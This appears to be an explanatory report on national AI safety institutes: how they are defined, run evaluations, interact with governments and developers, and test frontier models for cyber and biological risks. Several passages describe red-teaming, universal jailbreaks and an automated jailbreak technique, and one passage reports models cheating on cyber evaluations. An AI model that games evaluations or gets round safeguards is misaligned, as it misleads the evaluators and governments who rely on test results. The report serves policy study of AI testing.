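# National AI safety institutes: how their work differs and how new ones can avoid duplication

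## What a national AI safety institute is

A national AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI for risks and advises its government about them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and around a dozen governments now have one or are building one. The institutes work mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They typically run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Most institutes have no authority to make companies act.

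Analysts group national AI safety institutes together because they have similar purposes and histories and represent their countries at the same international meetings. Official names are a poor guide to which bodies belong in the group. The British and American institutes no longer have "safety" in their names, and Singapore's began as a Digital Trust Centre at a university.

### What the first institutes had in common

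*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) surveyed seven jurisdictions and identified a "first wave" made up of the British, American and Japanese institutes, which closely resemble each other. All three are technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers.

Each institute is part of a ministry or one of its agencies. The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. The Japanese institute belongs to an information-technology agency under the economy ministry. State backing helps institutes gain access. A company that refuses a government tester has to consider the risk of stricter rules later, and other agencies can give a government body information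 they would withhold from a university or a charity. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy website, says that some tests that touch national security may be open only to government bodies with authority to handle sensitive material.

Araujo and colleagues also think that public status makes it harder for an interest group to capture an institute. But it exposes the institute to pressure from politicians. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, reports that officials at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry.

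The technical character of these institutes shows mainly in their hiring. The US centre recruited Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback, and the UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for his work on AI safety via debate. The focus on advanced AI follows the declaration that governments signed at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. It singled out deliberate misuse and loss of human control of frontier AI, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of most concern. Such an institute leaves AI in hospitals, banks or schools to the agencies that already oversee them. Some critics see this as a fault because the institute can overlook bias and fairness.

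Having no regulatory powers keeps an institute small, fast and out of some political fights, but it also limits what the institute can do. CEPA, a Washington think tank, observed in 2026 that the UK institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

### Two bodies that strain the definition

The EU AI Office has a much wider job than the first three institutes. It enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and can penalise companies that break it. It also has an AI safety unit, treats evaluating general-purpose models as a core activity, and represents the EU wherever the institutes meet, though a strict definition of a safety institute would exclude it because of its wider job. Araujo and colleagues describe it as a distinct institution from the same period as the first wave. *AI Safety Institutes* treats it as a regulator whose safety unit also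 does an institute's work.

The second description seems better. In May 2024, a group of governments meeting in Seoul signed a statement of intent that describes these institutes by what they do: "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". This wording does not mention powers, and the "and/or" means that a body can qualify by doing only one of these activities. By that standard, the AI Office is an AI safety institute that also has regulatory powers. Institutes commonly lack such powers, but the definition does not require this.

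Regulatory power changes an institute's relationship with developers. The UK institute acts as a scientific partner and has to rely on developers' goodwill for disclosure. The AI Office can compel some disclosure, but it may also penalise a developer that reveals a flaw.

Germany's new institute raises the same problem in a less visible form. The German government describes it as purely non-regulatory, and by that description it fits the usual definition better than the AI Office does. But it is starting as a "virtual" institution, with staff and capacity from the Federal Office for Information Security and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, both of which have enforcement powers. The Bundesnetzagentur coordinates enforcement of the AI Act within Germany and is the federal market surveillance authority for product sectors that had none (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). *Germany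 Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer might worry about: that it shares confidential information with the institute, the Bundesnetzagentur learns of it, and the Bundesnetzagentur then asks the European Commission to use its powers against the developer. The paper suggests that the institute might pass only general findings to its two parent agencies, and nothing about a particular developer. Whether the institute is non-regulatory in practice will depend on a barrier of that sort.

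The German arrangement also extends beyond advanced AI. *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, a dpa-AFX news report on the opening, says that the information security office will handle "security" (protection against attacks and misuse) and the network regulator "safety" (unintended faults). The report's examples of faults, a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour, are real risks but have little to do with frontier models.

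### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues sort the work of the first institutes into three functions, with evaluation as the activity that connects them.

The institutes' research is mostly practical. Apart from designing tests, the UK institute has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, and has run a grant programme for outside researchers. Japan announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own and planned to adopt methods developed by other institutes. Research is therefore a "core function" of the three institutes only in a loose sense.

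Developing a standard means finding good practice and writing it down as a procedure that others can repeat. The next stage, setting the standard, means turning it into a rule that organisations act on, often an enforceable one. Institutes mostly develop standards. In July 2024 the US centre published a draft guide to managing the misuse risks of powerful models. It has also published a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. The Japanese institute published a "crosswalk", a document that matches Japan's AI guidelines for business to NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The UK institute left standard-setting to a separate AI Standards Hub. Only the EU AI Office works on standards as part of a regulatory process.

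Cooperation includes agreements between institutes, work with companies and academics, and attempts to build scientific consensus, such as the international report on AI safety that the UK initiated. Research, standards and cooperation all involve evaluation. Researchers devise tests, standards specify how to run them, and governments can then discuss the results in shared terms.

Araujo and colleagues call this account, from October 2024, a snapshot. At that time only the UK institute had published substantial evaluations, so "evaluation at the centre" described American and Japanese plans more than their output. The US centre has since published evaluations too. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. Araujo and colleagues also suspected that a second wave of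 institutes would give more weight to innovation and benefits, with France likely to be the first. There are some signs of this. Germany wants its institute to assess the opportunities of advanced models as well as the risks, and the US centre's present mandate includes the state of international competition. The three functions describe three early institutes, so they may be an incomplete template for a new one.

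### How an evaluation runs

In December 2025 a group of institutes met in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference, to compare how they test. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records what they did and didn't agree on. The steps are easiest to follow using one example, such as the risk that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon.

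Before they build anything, the testers write down what they want to learn and why. Some also write a risk model, a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. In the weapon example, a person with modest training might ask an AI model for help and get a step they could not have worked out alone, which takes their plan further. The institutes left open whether every evaluation needs a risk model, since a score on a public set of test questions can be informative without one.

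Anyone can send questions to a model already on sale, but to test an unreleased one, an institute needs pre-deployment access, which is the developer's permission to test before the public release. In the United States, developers grant this access through voluntary agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing both before and after release. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access lets them examine its internal workings. Testers may also get the model either before or after the final rounds of training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Testing only the finished version may miss abilities that this training has hidden.

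The testers must also decide whether to test a model or an AI system, meaning the product built on the model, including its tools, data sources and filters. The institutes agreed that evaluators should test systems but have not settled how to do it.

The next step is the testing itself, which in our example has two parts. The first measures capability, such as how well the model answers expert questions in biology or carries out a long task with software tools. Testers usually try to draw out the model's best performance, a practice known as elicitation, because a badly worded question makes a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is. If they want to learn how a product behaves in ordinary use, they imitate ordinary use instead. The second part tests safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters on its answers. The usual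 method is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. A trick that works is called a "jailbreak". A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The two parts measure different things, since a model may be able to answer difficult questions about pathogens and still be hard to misuse.

Testers check raw scores by reading transcripts of the model's work, because a failure may come from a broken tool and a success from a shortcut that the test's designers overlooked. They also estimate how uncertain the result is. Their report should then describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and state the main findings in terms a policymaker can follow. For dangerous capabilities, publishing that much detail is risky, because an attacker could use a full account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model.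 The institutes did not agree on how much to publish.

Institutes report some findings to the developer first. According to CEPA, the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before the launch. This is decent evidence that testing before release can change a product, but weaker evidence that the product was then safe, because nobody knows how many flaws the testers missed. The same article says the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

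### Foundings, renamings and the Network

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023. Britain and the United States both announced their institutes at the Bletchley summit that November. Japan founded its own in February 2024, and the EU AI Office started work in the first half of 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Canada and South Korea launched institutes the same month, France launched one in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025.

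Several of these bodies have changed their names, some more than once:

| Body | Names, with the date of each |
|---|---|
| UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023); Frontier AI Taskforce (September 2023); AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| US centre | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (October 2026) |
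| The Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024); International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

The British and American name changes of 2025 accompanied changes in mandate. The American name change of October 2026 instead came from President Trump's order in September that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In the centre's name, the new term just means AI, although researchers reserve it for AI that surpasses humans at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out.

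In early 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which coordinates the Network this year, listed ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership is not a reliable guide to which countries have an institute. Australia was a member for a year before it announced an institute, and Kenya joined without having published any details of one. India announced an institute in January 2025 but is not on the list. Germany and Italy took part in the Seoul agreement but are not on the list either.

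On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute, and on 31 August the government announced that it would open in Berlin. Pralle and colleagues think Germany's joint statements with Britain and France suggest that the institute will join the other institutes' network.

CEPA says Brazil, Israel and China have also founded institutes, but the evidence for this is thin. The closest match in Brazil is a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI, to be set up at the Federal University of Minas Gerais. *Governo lança plano de IA que inclui supercomputadores*, a TNOnline news report on the government's plan of August 2026, describes the centre as a place for research and advice on safety standards. That role would satisfy the Seoul wording, but the centre was then only a plan, and the report does not call it an AI safety institute. China had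 an "AI Safety Network" of research organisations by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues saw little sign of government involvement in it. CEPA gives no name, founding date or ministry for an Israeli institute.

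## Why a country might want its own institute

The argument for a national institute has four premises:

1. A government needs technical judgement about AI.
2. Developers' claims about their own models are not enough to go on.
3. Foreign institutes will not supply everything the government needs.
4. A national body can supply the rest at an acceptable cost.

Each of these reasons faces a serious objection. Some of the replies are good, but several of them support a body that is smaller than the UK's institute or different from it.

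### What technical judgement is for

A government that lacks expertise can pass laws and then fail to apply them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave an example from the Industrial Revolution in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Parliament had passed laws to protect children who worked in mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

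Unlike the inspectors, the UK institute has no law to enforce. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The institute could report a serious fault and the company could still release the model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

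One reply is that an institute's advice can change what the government itself does. On 30 November 2026 the UK institute published a letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the letter said current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, although the directors were highly uncertain about this. The same day Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check developers' work. The letter was not the only influence on him, since the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he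 had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. A new committee does not make any model safer, but the prime minister did get a technical opinion from people who don't work for a developer.

Governments can also act on their own computer systems without any authority over AI companies. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

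The committee proposes a regulator separate from the institute, with powers to demand independent verification of safety claims and to delay or prohibit a release, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the evidence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* likewise argues that regulatory duties would threaten the institute's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. On this view, the institute's lack of powers is a reason to create a regulator alongside it, and that regulator would also need technical judgement.

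### Leicht's argument about middle powers

Even a regulator has limited reach, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht builds a wider argument on this fact for safety advocates who hope to use middle powers to put pressure on American developers. Middle powers here are countries other than the United States and China that have some wealth and influence.

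A law can change how a foreign company builds its product by setting conditions for entering a large market. The EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to do this with AI, but Leicht thinks the approach no longer works. A developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US administration to push back. Such laws also work best when few politicians are paying attention, and AI is now a major political issue. Leicht expects even less from treaties, since no US government will let other countries dictate its AI policy. These attempts also make AI safety look like a foreign cause to Americans, and they require middle powers to use scarce influence in Washington on a global mission when their own interests are under pressure.

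Leicht would rather have these countries prepare for AI's effects. Criminals may target these countries early, because their populations are rich and their governments are slow to build defences. If AI moves income from their workers to American companies, their governments can do little to tax and redistribute it. Governments that feel threatened might try to halt AI development by using their position in the semiconductor supply chain. So Leicht recommends that these countries invest in defences against misuse and adopt national strategies that take the economic disruption seriously.

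This counts against an institute whose main purpose is to change how American companies build their models, but the argument is stronger against laws than against technical help. OpenAI fixed the flaws that the UK institute found in GPT-5, although no British law required it to. The institute influenced the product's safeguards, but not whether OpenAI would go on to build something more powerful. That influence lasts only as long as the developer and Washington allow it.

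Preparing for AI's effects takes much of the same expertise. To choose sensible defences, a government needs to know which attacks current models make easier. Some of these models are "open-weight", meaning the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models and that such models are difficult to control once released. An institute can test them without anyone's permission.

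If Leicht is right, a middle power should prefer an institute that studies released models and the country's own weaknesses to one that waits for early access to American products. Leicht's point about scarce talent and money also applies within an institute, since a tester assigned to an unreleased model cannot work on national defences at the same time.

### Developers' claims and private evaluators

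Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law, the hearings also showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Former employees described commercial pressures and said that contracts can discourage staff from raising concerns. A government with no other source of information therefore can't tell a careful company from a careless one, though none of this proves that any particular claim is false.

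However, a government might leave the checking to existing independent evaluators. CEPA cites METR, a research institute in Berkeley that specialises in testing whether models can replicate autonomously, and Apollo Research, a London-based start-up that looks for deception and scheming. Different risks require different expertise, and even the UK institute does not cover them all. A new national institute would probably take years to match these groups in their own fields.

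However, a government may not get to see what independent evaluators find. METR, one such evaluator, wrote a report in October 2026 on how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. Anthropic did not provide it, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked again on 4 December, this time for a confidential copy. Although Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, the MPs responsible for scrutinising AI policy still could not read the whole report.

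Developers can also choose who evaluates their models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), it soon afterwards promised "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. This suggests that private evaluators may sometimes get more access to a company than a government can, which is a good reason to keep them but not to rely on them alone.

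A national institute would have no right to the missing pages of METR's report either, but it has the advantage that its staff work for the government. They can run tests that ministers ask for and brief ministers on results too sensitive to publish, although their agreements with developers may restrict what they can pass on.

### What a country can read for free

A strong objection to founding a national institute is that a government wanting a state-backed tester could free-ride on the one Britain pays for. According to CEPA, the UK institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes its methods and findings on Inspect, its open-source testing platform. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. On 30 November Burnham said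 he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries.

The published results contain a lot that a foreign official could use. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across the board, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier.

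A small state that built an institute to repeat this work would learn little for its money, except where an independent check is useful. Whether it can rely on British publications instead depends on what it lacks: access to models, access to test results, or the skill to interpret those results.

A government with access to a model can investigate its own questions, such as whether the safeguards hold in its national language, which it can't do just by reading British reports. Before a model is released, only its developer can grant access, and the developer's own government may object.

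Free-riding works much better for test results, although outsiders get only an edited version. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) explains why institutes may withhold results even from each other. Companies might be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they know the findings will be shared. Governments may also refuse to share results that affect national security, such as how well a model assists with cyberattacks. Adan and colleagues still favour sharing some results, because this would keep institutes informed even if only a few could test the models.

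A government needs expertise to work out what a result means for its own country. Whether the apprentice-level figure should worry a particular country depends on what software its hospitals and power companies run, and how quickly they patch it. Officials also need to notice when a result is out of date. The UK institute found that the length of cyber task an AI system could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. If that rate held, the current figure would be almost three times the figure from a year ago. Foreign institutes have little reason to do this work for every other country, although Burnham's offer might cover some of it.

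So the free-rider objection holds against an institute that would mostly repeat British tests. The country might still need experts to read and apply what others publish, but a handful could be enough.

### Dependence on allies

A free-rider also has to assume that the supply will continue. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The ban applied even to foreign employees of American companies and to cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic responded a day later by suspending both models for everyone. On 26 June it announced that Washington would allow a restricted release of Mythos 5. The Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions on both models, less than three weeks after imposing them, according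 to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

In July, researchers at Oxford warned the UK Parliament that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. They said the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, because foreign cloud providers own and operate most of the rest. If those companies or their governments restricted access, servers in the UK could become unusable. The researchers also said that foreign companies develop and host the leading models, and can change or withdraw their commercial terms (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

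The other warning came from MPs, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July. It said the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for technologies that matter to growth and national security, as quoted in eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the American ban was a "watershed moment" and had proved that "there is actually a kill switch". Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026) reproduces her statement.

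The MPs were criticising a policy that relied on leverage. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* explains that the government had held that Britain could have a sovereign capability without owning the whole chain of technology behind it. In October 2025 a minister had told Parliament that agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere would help ensure "resilient access" to their models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The June ban exposed a gap in this plan, because an agreement with a company does not bind the company's government.

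Both warnings were mainly about the use of AI throughout the economy and the state, rather than testing, and an institute does not supply chips or models. The Oxford researchers instead recommend sovereign control over the computing behind critical national functions. They also want an international consortium, with partners such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, to develop advanced AI as European countries jointly built CERN and Airbus.

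But by September the problem also affected testing. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute (AISI) access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. Later that month it emerged that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. AISI and its American counterpart had earlier announced a very different arrangement, in which they would share access to models and test them jointly.

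On 12 October Narayan said the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether this would last, the minister said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

These events are a weaker argument for new institutes than they may seem. Britain's institute is the best funded of its kind, yet the US government could still interrupt its work. A new institute would also need US permission and would have less to offer in return.

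Supporters have also hoped that institutes would bring diplomatic benefits. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) argued that an institute would give Australia "a seat at the table" and make it less dependent on other countries, which might use that dependence as a bargaining chip. Australia joined the Network before it had an institute, so it did not need one to get a seat. It is harder to judge whether an institute improves a country's bargaining position. Narayan reportedly lobbied for the October reversal, and credited a summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking. The institute's expertise may have helped, but people outside the talks cannot tell how much.

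A national institute removes one layer of dependence. A country that uses British results relies on Britain to publish them and on the United States to let Britain do the testing. With its own testers, the country can examine a model once it is on sale or available to download, and can assess a developer's claims even when British testers have lost access. It needs skilled staff to do this, but it doesn't need early access to models.

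### Cost and conflicting tests

A government can run a testing body for much less than Britain spends, an amount that would put off most small states. The UK institute's budget is about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, a Greek news report from September 2026. News Times reported in May that the institute had £360 million in government backing, while the US centre was expected to receive only about $10 million in 2026. The UK institute also started small, with just over 30 staff in London when it announced a San Francisco office, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

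Separate institutes may burden developers too. CEPA warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies could face a confusing patchwork of overlapping evaluations. Its examples include a G7 project led by Japan, the EU's AI Act, public and classified testing in the United States, and principles from a United Nations panel. The article's author holds a Google public policy fellowship, and Google would be among the companies affected, but the concern is reasonable. If ten institutes each want early access on their own terms, a developer could spend weeks meeting their requests or start refusing them.

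Companies can refuse most institutes' requests because those institutes have no power to compel them. Conflicting tests do the most damage when a company must pass them before it can sell a product, and regulators impose that kind of requirement. Adan and colleagues also expect cooperation on testing procedures to make it easier for companies to work with evaluators in different countries. But they note that new members of the Network might have weaker cybersecurity, which is serious if they handle unreleased models. The burden on developers is therefore a better argument against another institute seeking pre-deployment access than against a team that tests released models.

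Writing shortly before the Network first met, Adan and colleagues wanted more countries to take part, because no country is immune to dangers such as autonomous cyberattacks. But they warned that it might be "a wasteful duplication of resources" for every country to create an institute in order to join. Their warning applies only to institutes created for that purpose, and they did not estimate what an institute costs or how many would be too many.

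### Alternatives to a full institute

Adan and colleagues relay a suggestion that regional institutes could each represent many countries. Neighbours would pool their money and their few experts, and developers would deal with one organisation instead of several. The EU AI Office, the nearest existing case, has not removed the demand for national bodies, since France and Germany have both chosen to create their own.

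A regional institute would also struggle to handle secret information. Adan and colleagues think that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence. A region without such ties would have to leave the most sensitive tests to its members or go without those tests. The institute's experts would also work at a regional headquarters, away from the ministries and hospitals that need advice. Regional bodies look most useful for expensive work that is much the same everywhere, such as building test software.

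A small team inside an existing agency would be better at giving local advice. In a national cybersecurity agency, for example, it could read the British results alongside people who know which of the country's systems are vulnerable. It would be cheap, and the government could enlarge it later. Such a team would differ from an institute partly in size, since existing institutes also sit inside ministries or agencies. A team that advises on safety or writes guidance could meet the Seoul definition of an institute.

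A five-person team can't test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks at once, and the agency may move its staff to other work when a more familiar emergency comes along. Small teams might also have trouble getting attention abroad. Adan and colleagues proposed an "associate" membership tier in the Network that would suit them. Countries whose AI safety work is still at an early stage would join working groups and receive some shared resources, but would not vote.

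Governments can also hire a specialist evaluator or a university group for a particular job. This is probably the quickest way to answer a narrow technical question, such as whether a chatbot that a ministry plans to use will leak personal data. It also gives a small state access to specialists it could never keep busy all year. But a contractor has no guaranteed access to unreleased models, and a developer may limit what the contractor can tell its client. The government also loses much of the knowledge when the contract ends, which is a problem in a field where the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks a government must "constantly refresh" its capabilities.

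The client also has to know what to ask for. An official who can't tell a well-designed evaluation from a poor one may pay for an impressive report that doesn't answer the question, so outside expertise works better as an addition to a small team than as a replacement for it. A country with both, and with the published British results, would have most of what the four premises require. The case for a full institute is strongest where a country has something to test that nobody else is likely to test, such as safeguards in its own language.

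## What the British and American institutes do

A government that founds an AI safety institute today will probably start by copying the British or the American one. The UK institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, publishes many of its findings and does its own research on making models safer. The US centre develops voluntary standards, tests American models by agreement with their developers, and assesses Chinese ones. Politicians have changed the remits of both since 2023, and the US centre went through another upheaval in 2026, so older descriptions of either may be out of date.

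### The UK institute's remit and its place in government

The British institute began with a very wide remit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, from November 2023, promised tests for everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave the institute its present name and narrowed its remit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute at the time, listed the new priorities in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and stopped focusing on bias and freedom of speech.

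Kyle's reason, given in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was that the institute's staff are scientists, not politicians, and should not be deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. But a tester can measure whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one group than to another, and leave ministers to decide what to do about it. Kyle's argument therefore supports a narrower exclusion than the one he made. DSIT also said that the institute's work would not change, and some work on social harms did continue. In September 2025, for example, AISI published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters.

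Andy Burnham broke up DSIT soon after becoming prime minister, and responsibility for the institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026). Many descriptions of the institute are now out of date. Even the web page with de Zoete and Burnikell's letter of 30 November still placed it in DSIT.

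### Cyber tests and the Mythos evaluation

The institute runs two main kinds of cyber test. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. In a "cyber range", it has to carry out an entire attack on a simulated network, step by step. The second kind is closer to what a real intruder does because the model has to link the steps together, which it may fail to do even if it is good at each one.

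AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 collects two years of results from more than 30 models, released between 2022 and October 2025. The testers usually ran each task ten times per model. They measured a task's length by how long they estimated a human expert would need. In early 2023 the best models could complete cyber tasks of less than ten minutes without help, and by mid-2025 they could complete tasks of over an hour. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

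The report estimated that this length took at most about eight months to double, but that soon looked too long. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

In April 2026 the institute used both kinds of test to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities alarmed several governments. The institute found continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on the multi-step simulations. The second finding is more worrying because the simulations cover whole attacks. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish, presumably after Mythos.

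Scores like these can be too low or too high. Standard tests limit how much computing power an agent can use, and the institute showed in mid-2026 that raising the limit changes the measured ability and lets agents solve harder tasks. A capped test can therefore understate what an agent could do for a well-funded attacker. But in July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating can raise a model's score above its actual skill. A simulation also can't show how a model would do against a company whose staff notice the attack and respond.

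The institute applies the same tests to open-weight models. In July 2026 it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This is one of the institute's more useful measurements for a government that has to defend hospitals and power companies, because it shows roughly how long defenders have between an ability first appearing and anyone being able to download it.

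### Chemistry and biology

The chemical and biological tests start with knowledge and move towards practical work. For the knowledge tests, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in biology, a score of roughly 61%.

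The institute also asks models for protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, because knowing the answers is not enough to make anything. A grader marks each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. To check whether the marks were valid, the institute had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory.

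In the most informative experiment, AISI asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for viral recovery, some using a frontier model and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the model group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, a success rate of one in five in the internet group would correspond to a little over half in the model group. The experiment shows that the model helped substantially with planning, but people would still have to carry out the plan.

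At the time, models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to design one from start to finish, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

AISI's work in this field now extends beyond chatbots. In October 2026 it studied whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. It found that the method works, but that the effect may not last if someone trains the model further. A companion study tested whether coding agents can rebuild a published biological AI tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool offers less protection than its owners hope.

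### Safeguards, alignment and persuasion

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that joint red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers' protections have improved a lot. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some types of malicious request. Attacks have improved too. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

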